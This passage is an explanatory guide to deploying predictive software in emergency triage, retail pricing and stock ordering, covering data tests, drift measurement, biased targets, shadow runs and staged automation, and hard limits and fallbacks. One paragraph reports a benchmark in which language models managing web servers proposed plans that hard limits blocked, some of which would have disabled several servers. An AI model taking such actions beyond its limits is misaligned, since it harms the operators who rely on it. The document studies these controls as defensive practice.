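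Practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of people who turn experimental models into working systems, described replacing visual inspection of the data with automatic tests. These check that values fall within a set range, the expected inputs are present and not too many values are missing. One participant wrote tests that deliberately stop the process when the data fails them. If a triage system stops, a patient with chest pain needs another way to get a decision, whereas a weekly stock order can wait while someone investigates.

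Tight ranges catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. If a deployer tests 200 inputs every day and each test independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm a day is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Staff may soon stop reading the alerts. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) warns about this fatigue and about overly general tests, which miss errors specific to the business. It suggests basing tests on how a program uses the data. For example, a blank postcode may be harmless to a program that forecasts national demand but not to one that plans deliveries.

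*PrismaDV* (2026) reports that engineers often write tests for one input at a time, cover only some inputs, and add more tests after something fails. Testing inputs separately also misses impossible combinations. For example, an upper blood pressure of 80 and a lower one of 120 are each possible on their own, but the upper figure cannot be below the lower one.

Comparing sources can reveal errors that look plausible in isolation, including some errors in stock records. But the sources have to describe the same moment. A stock count from nine o'clock will not match the shelf at noon, because customers have been buying all morning.

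Records used to confirm each other must also be independent. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026), a report on software that extracts facts from patient records, cites research that found widespread duplication in American clinical notes. If two notes list the same allergy, one may be a copy of the other. Where the software was in use, many documents also lacked details such as their author or the period of care they covered. Clinicians could work around these gaps because they knew the institution, but the software could not.

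### What to do about a missing vital sign

Triage software that receives no oxygen reading can fill in a normal value, fill in a cautious one, or pass the case to a person. Suppose a department sees 1,000 patients in five days, and 100 of them have no oxygen reading. Of those 100, 10 have dangerously low oxygen, and the software would flag four of those 10 based on other signs, such as fast breathing. A doctor needs 20 minutes for each flagged patient, and a nurse needs three minutes to take a reading.

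| Response | Low-oxygen patients flagged | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a normal value | 4 of 10 | None |
| Fill in a cautious value | 10 of 10 | 90 false alarms, or 30 hours of a doctor's time |
| Ask a nurse to take the reading | 10 of 10, if every reading succeeds | 100 readings, or 5 hours of a nurse's time |

In this invented example, taking the reading is clearly best. Using the cautious value identifies the same patients but takes up a quarter of the time of a doctor on constant duty, which delays everyone else. It is more useful as a temporary measure while the patient waits for the nurse.

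Filling in a normal value is safe only if the reading is missing for a harmless reason. A nurse may skip it because the patient has a sprained ankle and looks well. But the sensor may fail because poor circulation has made the patient's fingers cold, which can be a sign of serious illness. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes a similar mistake in computer networks. If software loses the alarm signal from a connection and assumes the connection is healthy, it can send traffic through a failing connection and cause an outage.

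Developers can also give the model a separate input that records whether the reading is missing. The model can then learn how patients without readings fared. This works only while the reasons for missing readings stay the same, so a new sensor or a change in the nurses' routine could make its predictions wrong.

Most people who use a symptom checker at home have no oxygen sensor and no nurse to take a reading. If the software substituted a cautious value for the missing oxygen reading, it would send nearly all of them to hospital. It should rely on questions that people can answer at home, and refer them to a person when an essential answer is missing.

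In stock ordering, the cautious value for a missing count depends on whether running out or ordering too much costs more.

### Measuring drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, that makes a trained model less accurate. The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the shares of different groups have moved:

PSI = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

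Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a hospital trained its triage model when 50% of patients were under 40, 30% were aged 40 to 69, and 20% were 70 or older. The shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Age group | Old share | New share | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.6) | 0.102 |
| 40 to 69 | 30% | 30% | 0 × ln(1) | 0 |
| 70 or older | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(2) | 0.139 |
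| Total | | | | 0.241 |

*Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives a rule of thumb that any value above 0.2 is a significant change, so 0.24 would raise an alarm. Others set the threshold at 0.25. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) quotes a rule under which 0.24 is only a small change.

Neither level accounts for the number of cases. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) recommends multiplying the index by nm / (n + m), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples, and comparing the result with a threshold that chance alone would rarely exceed. For three groups, a threshold of 5.99 would be exceeded by chance about 5% of the time. With 40 patients in each sample, an index of 0.241 gives 4.8, so chance could explain the change. With 5,000 in each,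 even an index of 0.0024 gives 6.0, which is above the threshold.

One of Ba's simulations uses a bank's chatbot that receives 5,000 messages a week. The share asking about account balances rises from 25% to 33%, but the index is only 0.036, which counts as little change under the usual rule. That is still more than nine times the level that chance alone would rarely exceed. A real change can be unimportant, and Ba calls this one small and not an emergency, so a deployer should also ask whether the change is large enough to affect the system's decisions. Repeated testing also creates false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year, assuming the weeks are independent.

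*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that small groups can dominate the index. A group that grows from 0.5% to 8% adds 0.21 by itself, enough to set off the alarm. If a group appears in only one of the samples, the index becomes infinite. Someone should check which group caused such an alarm before dismissing it, since the model may be unable to handle a new type of patient or product.

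The index cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, because its formula contains only the groups' shares. Suppose the age groups stay at 50%, 30% and 20% of patients, but a severe strain of flu raises the risk of intensive care for patients of 70 or older from 5% to 15%. Among 1,000 patients, 200 are in that group, so the number of them needing intensive care rises from 10 to 30. The index for age is zero, and a model that relies on age still estimates their risk at 5%. The hospital can find the error only by comparing predictions with what happened to patients.

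### When shoppers changed their habits

In early 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic changed both what people bought and what their purchases implied about future demand. Heaven reported in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* that phone cases, chargers and Lego disappeared from Amazon's ten most common searches within days. By mid-April, all ten were for items such as toilet paper, masks and disinfectant. Futurism reported that one online retailer's system was ordering stock that no longer matched what was selling.

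A drift check could have shown that shoppers' purchases had changed, but not what they would buy next. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs of toilet paper a week, then sells 300 a week for two weeks. A forecast that averages the last four weeks predicts 200. But customers now have 400 extra packs, which would last four weeks if they use toilet paper at the usual rate, so demand could drop close to zero. An article in Fortune (March 2020) pointed out that a human analyst would expect this drop, but the software would not predict it.

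Instacart, the grocery delivery service, checked results and noticed a problem with the model it used to predict whether a shop would have a product in stock. According to Fortune (2020), the accuracy of a measure of how many items were found in a shop dropped from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. The engineers saw from this drop that they needed to retrain the model. The figures concern product availability, so they don't show how inaccurate demand forecasts were.

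Retraining on the new data may prepare a model for another crisis, but it may also lead it to treat stockpiling as normal demand. Fortune's March article suggested keeping different models for different conditions and using the more efficient but more fragile kind in normal times, though someone would still have to decide when normal times had ended.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

A system can pass every check on its inputs and still make bad decisions because its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. This care was meant for patients with complex medical needs. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, on the assumption that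 sicker patients cost more.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting it. The software treated this lower spending as a sign of better health, even though race was not one of its inputs. The researchers calculated that if Black and white patients with the same score were equally healthy, the proportion of patients above this cut-off who were Black would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

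No check on the inputs would have caught this, because the insurance records could be recent, complete, in the right format and free of drift. Comparing predictions with outcomes would not have caught it either if the outcome was cost. At the middle of the risk range, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the software predicted spending about equally well for both groups.

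The researchers trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different target, to see how much the choice of target mattered. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
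| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so the choice of what to predict depends on whether the programme is meant to treat sick people or to save money.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost target with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the inputs and the training method unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it does not show how many patients received better care. The manufacturer planned to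 include the improvement in a later version.

Human reviewers had not corrected the problem. Doctors could consider patients who scored above a lower cut-off, and 19.2% of the patients who eventually enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9%. A doctor considering one patient at a time may see that the patient is ill, but the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of patients.

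Emergency triage can have the same fault. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer found that a history of acute sinusitis predicts a later stroke in medical records, according to the business school Chicago Booth. This is probably because people who see a doctor about a blocked nose are also more likely to get a diagnosis when they have a stroke. A hospital that used such a model to set priorities could favour people who seek care often over people who are sicker. In retail, models trained on sales have a similar problem because sales records leave out customers who wanted an item that was out of stock, which is known as censored demand.

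A deployer can check for a wrong target by choosing a second measure closer to the purpose of the decision and seeing whether people with the same score differ on it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for doing this with little data. It used the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets, and could identify the least biased of the three. The method can only compare recorded outcomes, so a hospital that never learns what happened to the patients it sent home cannot use their later health to test its triage software.

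## Testing the system and removing review in stages

A system with clean data and a sensible target can still make bad decisions once nobody checks them. A deployer can find out whether this happens at lower risk by removing review gradually.

| Stage | What it can show | Evidence needed to move on | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past cases | Whether predictions match recorded outcomes | Better results than the current method on recent cases kept out of training | The advantage disappears on newer cases or at one site |
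| Shadow run | Whether the system works on live data | Accuracy close to that on past cases, with enough serious cases to rule out a dangerous miss rate | Inputs fail to arrive, decisions come too late or accuracy falls |
| Advice to a reviewer | Which decisions reviewers change, and whether that helps | Overrides add little in a group of cases that the deployer can define in advance | Reviewers keep catching serious errors, or approve planted ones |
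| Automatic action on clear cases only | What happens when the system acts alone on those cases | Results no worse than under review in a randomised comparison | A serious error that a reviewer would have caught |
| Wider automation | The effect on a whole shop, market or department | The same comparison for each new group of cases | Harm above a level set beforehand |

These criteria are a suggestion, because no accepted standard exists. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for shadow runs in health care, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in routine use. A deployer should write down its own criteria before each stage starts, because people who have spent a year working on a system can usually find a reason to dismiss one bad result.

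### What past cases leave out

Testing a system on past cases is inexpensive and a good way to reject a bad one, but it cannot show what would have happened if people had made different decisions.

Suppose nurses assigned triage level 2 to 100 patients with chest pain, the software would have assigned level 4, and 98 of the patients went home well. Those outcomes don't show that level 4 would have been safe, because the patients saw a doctor quickly and no record shows how they would have fared after three hours in the waiting room. Similarly, a shop that has always charged 80 or 100 euros for a coat has no record of how many it would sell at the 60 euros its new system proposes.

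*AI as an intervention* recommends that health care use off-policy evaluation alongside shadow runs. This method uses past decisions to help estimate what would have happened if the system had made the choices. One common version counts only the past cases in which the actual decision matched the system's choice, and gives more weight to decisions that were unlikely at the time. Suppose a shop charged 80 euros on a random fifth of days and 100 on the rest, and the new system would charge 80 on Saturdays only. Each Saturday at 80 euros then counts five times, and each other day at 100 euros counts 1.25 times. If the system would charge 60 euros on Saturdays, no past Saturdays match. The method also needs the probability of each past decision, which is hard to know when a nurse relied on something nobody wrote down.

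### Why each site must test for itself

Test results from another organisation are even weaker evidence, as American hospitals found with software for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerted staff. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

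Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of patients with an alert went on to have sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to differing definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had stepped in, because a warning has little value when a doctor is already treating the patient.

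Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original model with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and reported a pooled AUC of 0.65.

Those results came from the original model. In 2022 Epic released a revised version, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. All four systems had adjusted the new model first, so the study does not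 show how well it works without adjustment. In August 2025, 95 organisations used the revised version, while more than 100 still had the original.

The better model still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 on the 100-point scale and another needed 37. If the first had used 37, it would have caught fewer than 60%. The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers early scores unreliable without one. That excluded about 10% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30% at another.

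### What a shadow run adds

A hospital can test a model on its own live cases without risk to patients by hiding the model's results from the staff who treat them. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children did this with a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which have a blockage that needs surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) reports that the model's AUC fell from 0.90 on past cases to 0.50, no better than chance, on live ones. At the chosen threshold, it flagged every kidney.

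The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the blockages were on the right side, but giving the model this information barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. The test on past cases could not have revealed this problem, because its images came from the same set of files as the training images.

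The researchers had found the fix by experimenting with data from the first shadow run, so its success on those patients was weak evidence. They therefore retrained the model and did a second shadow run on new patients, where the AUC was 0.91.

A shadow run measures accuracy only if someone finds out what was wrong with each patient. Few of the 75 studies in the review of silent trials reported checking the software's output against the facts on site. A short run may also contain no unusual cases. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for separate tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before the software influences care.

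A shadow run cannot show how people would have reacted to the software's decisions, because those decisions never take effect. If the software proposes a price of 80 euros while the shop charges 100, the shop cannot see whether the lower price would have attracted more customers or led competitors to match it. In triage, a nurse may immediately see a patient whom the software would have told to wait, so the test cannot show whether that patient would have gone home or called an ambulance.

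Ordering systems have a further problem, because each decision changes the starting point for the next. A shadow system starts each morning with the stock that the manager's orders produced. If it would order slightly too much each day, the test never shows the excess building up in the warehouse.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose triage software flags every critical patient in a shadow run. If its true miss rate is p, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of such a clean result among n critical patients is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

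(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about

p = 3 / n

If the system misses none of 50 critical patients, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. To claim a rate under 1%, the hospital needs 300 critical patients with no misses, and each miss raises the number needed. If 5% of arrivals are critical, 300 critical patients means 6,000 arrivals, or a month in a department that sees 200 people a day.

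| Critical patients missed | Critical patients needed to claim under 1% | Arrivals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 474 | 9,480 |
| 2 | 630 | 12,600 |

A hospital should plan to test the software on more than 300 critical patients, because software with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of missing none of 300. The hospital also has to set the number of patients in advance and count every attempt. Software that misses 1% will pass the 300-patient test about 5% of the time, but if the hospital tests it ten times, making small changes that don't help between tests, the chance of at least one pass is 40%.

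The formula also depends on the hospital knowing which patients were critical. If nobody reports a missed patient's outcome back to the hospital, that patient is left out of both the misses and the total.

Repeated records of one patient do not count as separate cases. The second shadow run in Toronto included 75 records of blocked kidneys, but they came from 28 infants. A model that misreads one image of a kidney may well misread another image of the same kidney, so the evidence is closer to 28 cases than to 75. Retailers have the same problem on a larger scale. They can collect 30,000 prices in a day, but if one software fault can corrupt all of them, a day without a disaster is little evidence that the next day will be safe.

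### Learning from reviewers

Once the system advises a reviewer, the recommendations the reviewer accepts take effect, and the deployer can see how people respond. The deployer can then block a random share of overrides, as Zalando did, to see whether they help. A hospital cannot safely stop a nurse from treating someone sooner than the system recommends, but it can ask a senior clinician to judge a sample of cases where the nurse and the system disagreed, and some where they agreed, without saying which answer came from the software.

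A high acceptance rate alone does not justify removing the reviewer, because reviewers may have stopped checking the system's decisions, as JD.com's managers may have done. To find out whether nurses are still checking, a hospital can have them record their own decision before seeing the system's in a random sample of cases.

Advice can also distort the records that the deployer uses to judge it. In the 2026 sepsis study, Wong and colleagues warn that an alert may lead clinicians to order antibiotics and cultures, and their definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders. A false alarm could therefore prompt orders that help the patient meet the definition, making the alarm look correct. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new model came into use, which suggests that the effect was small there.

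### Automating only the clear cases

Next, the deployer can let the system act alone where its output is most certain and send everything else to a reviewer. A retailer might start with small price changes on products that have long sales histories. In medicine, the use with the most evidence is reading chest X-rays, where the software clears images it rates as normal and a radiologist reads the rest. That evidence may not carry over to emergency triage, because a patient can get worse during a three-hour wait, while an X-ray stays the same.

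Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* and reported that software handled an average of 42.3% of images automatically. Although they call this a weighted average, it is the plain average of 12 sets of images, so a set of 810 counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighted by the number of images, the average would be about 77%. Neither figure predicts how much a particular hospital could automate, because the results depend heavily on whose X-rays the researchers chose.

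| People X-rayed | Images | Handled automatically | Abnormal images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33.3% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% |
| General population, Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.1% |
| Hospital patients, Netherlands | 1,670 | 53.0% | 8.0% |
| Hospital patients, Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 0.9% |

Suppose a program clears 70% of normal images and wrongly clears 1% of abnormal ones. At a screening centre where 95% of images are normal, it clears 67% of all images. At a hospital where 30% are normal, the same program clears 22%. A supplier can therefore triple the share of images it advertises as cleared by testing the program on healthier people.

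In the Indian study, only 0.3% of images were abnormal. A program that called every image normal would have handled 100% of them and been right 99.7% of the time, so the 99.8% figure is almost no evidence of skill. The review's 28% figure for the Danish study is inflated in a different way. The review's own counts show that the software cleared 28% of the normal images, which is 8.5% of all images.

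The Moscow result looks the most impressive. Vasilev also led that study, which reports no false alarms among 315,201 normal images. It classed 45% of all images as abnormal, but the usual share is 1% to 20%, according to the review. The share may be this high because the study counted as abnormal every image the software held back. If so, the true miss rate would be higher than 0.1%.

Nine of the 11 studies used past images, and Vasilev and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the technology is ready for clinical use. They also describe a proposal to have two independent programs read each image and to settle any disagreement in the patient's favour. That would catch some misses, but not those that both programs make for the same reason.

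A hospital that lets the system clear 40% of its images as normal will save less than 40% of its radiologists' time, since normal images are usually the quickest to read. Before it automates more, it should have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images. Otherwise it can't measure how many errors the system makes on them.

### Choosing what to randomise

Automating more decisions changes conditions for everyone in a shop or hospital, so a test that compares individual items or patients can give the wrong answer. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) shows that such a test can even lead a seller to move a price in the wrong direction.

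Testing a higher price on only some products can give a misleading result if customers switch to similar products at the old price. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 similar coats a week at 100 euros each, and each coat costs the shop 60 euros. It raises the price of half the coats to 110 euros. Fifty customers leave, and another 100 switch to the coats that still sell for 100 euros. The shop makes a profit of 17,500 euros on the 350 test coats it sells and 24,000 euros on the 600 others. The higher price looks like a failure, but if the shop charged it for every coat, it would sell 900 and raise its weekly profit from 40,000 to 45,000 euros.

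In Johari and colleagues' model, such a test can make a profitable price rise look harmful, but never the reverse. When they fitted the model to published estimates for Airbnb, the home-rental website, this mistake was possible in every city market they examined. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) used a pricing experiment on Airbnb to study the remedy that Zalando chose, randomising similar items as a group. Randomising by customer would also avoid the switching, but it can anger shoppers. Amazon had to apologise and pay refunds after it tried this with DVDs in 2000, according to *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025).

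The right unit is usually the smallest one that contains most of the side effects.

| Randomise by | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Products are not substitutes and do not compete for space or stock | Hidden switching between products |
| Group of similar items | Customers switch within the group | Groups are hard to define |
| Shop | Products share shelves, staff or a delivery lorry | Few shops, which differ from each other |
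| Region | Customers move between shops, or patients share ambulances | Even fewer units |
| Week | The change affects the whole site or market at once | Effects carry over into the next week |

Emergency departments often need to compare software with nurses by switching the whole department between them from week to week. If a hospital instead assigns individual patients to software or a nurse, both groups wait for the same doctors. Software that flags more people as urgent moves them ahead of the nurse's patients, so it seems to shorten waits when it has only made the nurse's patients wait longer. Switching the whole department shows the effect on all patients. The hospital should exclude data from the first hours after each switch, when patients from the previous method are still in the queue.

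In shops, customers can distort a test that switches prices weekly by waiting for a cheaper week. Wu, Johari and colleagues (2024), in *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand*, calculate the error. Suppose a coat costs 95 euros in a random half of weeks and 100 in the rest, and customers value a gain next week at 80% of the same gain today. In a cheap week, everyone who values the coat at 95 euros or more buys it. In a full-price week, only those who value it at 110 or more buy it, because those who value it at between 95 and 110 do better to wait. The price differs by 5 euros between the two kinds of week, but the lowest valuation at which customers buy differs by 15, so customers appear three times as sensitive to price as they are.

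The shop can remove this error by testing a third price, but not by collecting more weeks of data. Suppose it charges 90 euros in a quarter of the weeks, 95 in another quarter and 100 in the remaining half. Customers then buy immediately only if they value the product at 90, 100 and 115 euros or more, respectively. The gaps between these values are 10 and 15 euros, and they would be equal if nobody waited. The second gap is 5 euros larger than the first, and subtracting this 5 from the first gap leaves 5 euros, the true price difference. A real shop sees only its sales, so it applies the same subtraction to sales figures. The correction is reliable only for small price steps and long experiments, and it makes the estimate noisier.

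Larger units also leave less independent evidence, as *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) explains, because an event such as a local festival moves all the sales in a region together. The standard formula for the number of independent observations that the data are worth is

Effective number = total observations / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of observations per shop and r is the correlation between observations in the same shop. With 20 shops, 5,000 sales in each and a correlation of only 0.01, the 100,000 sales give about as much information as 1,960 independent ones. Collecting more sales from the same shops would never raise this effective sample size above 2,000. A retailer that needs a more precise answer has to add shops, or switch each shop between review and automation several times and compare its results under each.

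## Limits, monitoring and taking back control

A test reveals only the faults that occur while it runs, so a deployer that removes human review also has to limit the damage from faults it has never seen. It can do this with alarms, automatic stops and hard limits, which block any decision outside a stated range. It also needs a simpler rule or a person to take over when the system stops.

### Limits on each decision, on change and on the total

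Suppose a fault makes pricing software try to raise a product's price from 10 euros to 20, but a hard limit caps increases at 10% a week. The price rises to 11 euros in the first week and 12.10 in the second, which gives someone time to notice. If nobody does, it reaches 19.49 euros in the seventh week and the full 20 in the eighth.

The deployer therefore needs a limit on cumulative change too, and has to choose what to measure the change from. If the software may go 25% above the price of 13 weeks earlier, it can still raise the product's price from 10 euros to 24.41 in a year. If it may go 25% above the last price that a person approved, it reaches 12.50 in the third week and can't go higher until a person approves a new price.

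Neither rule limits the total amount at stake. A shop that caps each stock order at 500 units can still place 200 such orders overnight. The budget that cut costs in the Beer Game simulation limited this total.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had no working limit on its total exposure on 1 August 2012, when its software sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than 460 million dollars. The American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the fault in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) to a technician who updated only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

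Knight limited order prices to within 9.5% of the market price. But that limit did not cover orders received before the market opened, including those that set off the fault, and it could not have caught a flood of normally priced orders anyway. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Knight's final positions totaled about $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly, the account passed its limit in about a second.

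### When a limit helps and when it blocks good decisions

A hard limit replaces the software's decision with a judgement that a person made earlier, which may be the worse of the two. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, worked out mathematically when the replacement pays. In their model, the software proposes a number, a person has set a cap, and the firm uses whichever is lower. The firm's loss grows as the decision moves away from the best one in either direction. The average benefit of the cap is

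Benefit = average of (loss at the software's decision − loss at the cap), counted as zero whenever the software's decision is below the cap

A cap at or above the best decision can never do harm, because it only changes decisions that were too high. A lower cap also blocks good decisions. In the earlier pricing example, the best price was 9 euros, and software that underestimated price elasticity charged 18. The table shows the profit under different caps.

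| Cap in euros | Profit when the software wrongly proposes 18 | Profit when it correctly proposes 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 12 | 2,531 | 3,000 |
| 9 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 8 | 2,848 | 2,848 |

The ideal cap equals the best price, but a firm that knew that price would not need the software. Of the other two caps, 8 euros is better than 12 only if the software makes this mistake about a third of the time or more. The right cap also changes with unit cost. If the cost rises from 6 euros to 10, the best price becomes 15 euros, and leaving the cap at 12 euros reduces profit by 22%. A firm can avoid this by setting the cap as a multiple of cost.

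Chen and colleagues' main result is that a cap usually adds nothing as good data accumulate, because the software's error shrinks towards zero while the cap stays as rough as before. They also found three situations in which more data does not correct the software and a cap can still help.

Pricing software may ignore a competitor's prices. Suppose a shop's sales are 100 − 2 × its own price + 0.5 × its competitor's price, and the two prices have always moved together. Software that tracks only the shop's own prices settles on 33.33 euros, the price that would suit both shops if they colluded. If the competitor charges 25 euros, matching that price raises the shop's revenue from 1,528 euros to 1,563, but matching a price of 15 euros cuts it from 1,361 euros to 1,163, so price matching needs its own minimum price.

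The software may also fit the wrong kind of demand curve. Chen and colleagues suggest limiting its price to the range between the tested prices on either side of the one that earned the most. In their illustration, demand falls steeply at first and then levels off, but the software fits a straight line. With test prices from 1 to 10 euros, the line gives a price of about 5.05, which is already within the limit. With a wider range of 11 test prices from 1 to 31 euros and the same demand, the line gives about 11.90. The limit reduces that to 7, which raises profit from 2.1 to 5.8 euros an hour. The best price, 4 euros, would earn 7.9.

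Faulty records are the third case. If one sales record in ten is 50 units too high, the forecast will be five units too high no matter how many records the software has. If true demand never exceeds 120 units, capping forecasts at 115 units or more cannot make them less accurate, and a cap above 125 has no effect.

Chen and colleagues did not test these results on a firm's data, and they assumed that the software uses simple linear regression without methods for handling outliers. They also measured average loss, which undervalues protection against rare disasters. For example, a maximum price on the 23-million-dollar textbook would have added almost nothing to average profit. A deployer can therefore use a wide limit to block decisions and a narrower one that only raises an alarm.

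### Watching for trouble before the outcomes arrive

Limits that take effect often are a warning sign, and *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on controlling autonomous systems, includes their frequency among the signals to monitor. In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), language models managed a group of web servers under hard limits. The limits took effect in 1.63% of decision steps overall, but in 5.2% for one small model. Sixty-two of the blocked plans would have taken two or three servers out of use at once. The models that never reached a limit included the best performers, but also one that did almost nothing, so a count of zero does not prove that a system is working.

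Suppose 2% of products normally reach the 10% price limit each week. If the weeks are independent, about 40 of 100,000 products will reach it two weeks in a row by chance, and about one will do so three weeks in a row. Raising an alarm after the third week would therefore cause few false alarms and catch the faulty price at 13.31 euros. Real price rises tend to come together, for example when a supplier raises its prices, so there would be more false alarms in practice.

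Such early signs matter most where the results of a decision come late or not at all.

| | Price | Stock order | Triage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the outcome | Hours or days for goods that sell quickly | Delivery time plus some weeks of sales | Days, or never |
| What to watch meanwhile | Orders per hour, margin per sale, prices at their limit | Total value on order, repeated orders, weeks of stock on the way | Share of patients at each level, levels that staff later raise, return visits |
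| Fallback | The last approved price, but never below cost | The usual order, minus stock already on its way | A nurse, or written rules that lean towards urgency |
| Harm the fallback can do | The price no longer suits costs or demand | Waste if demand has fallen | Longer queues |

The deployer has to find out for itself what happens to patients sent home. Suppose an online service tells 10,000 people a month to stay at home, and 20 of them need urgent care. A faulty update raises that number to 60. If the service hears about one such case in ten, its monthly count rises from two to six. Phoning 500 people chosen at random would find about one case before the update and three after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Matching all 10,000 people against hospital and death records could reveal nearly the whole increase. It would still miss anyone who suffered at home and recovered,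 so the phone calls are still useful for finding those cases.

An alarm also needs someone who will act on it. In the 90 minutes before the market opened, Knight's software sent staff 97 emails that named the fault, but the SEC found that nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior staff used a monitoring screen to watch the unwanted positions grow, but it did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

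### Stopping the system safely

*Assured autonomy* recommends responding in steps when a signal crosses its threshold. At first, the system may make only a narrower range of decisions. If the problem persists, a cautious rule takes over, and if the risk stays high, a person must approve each action. As in triage, a lower threshold means more false alarms.

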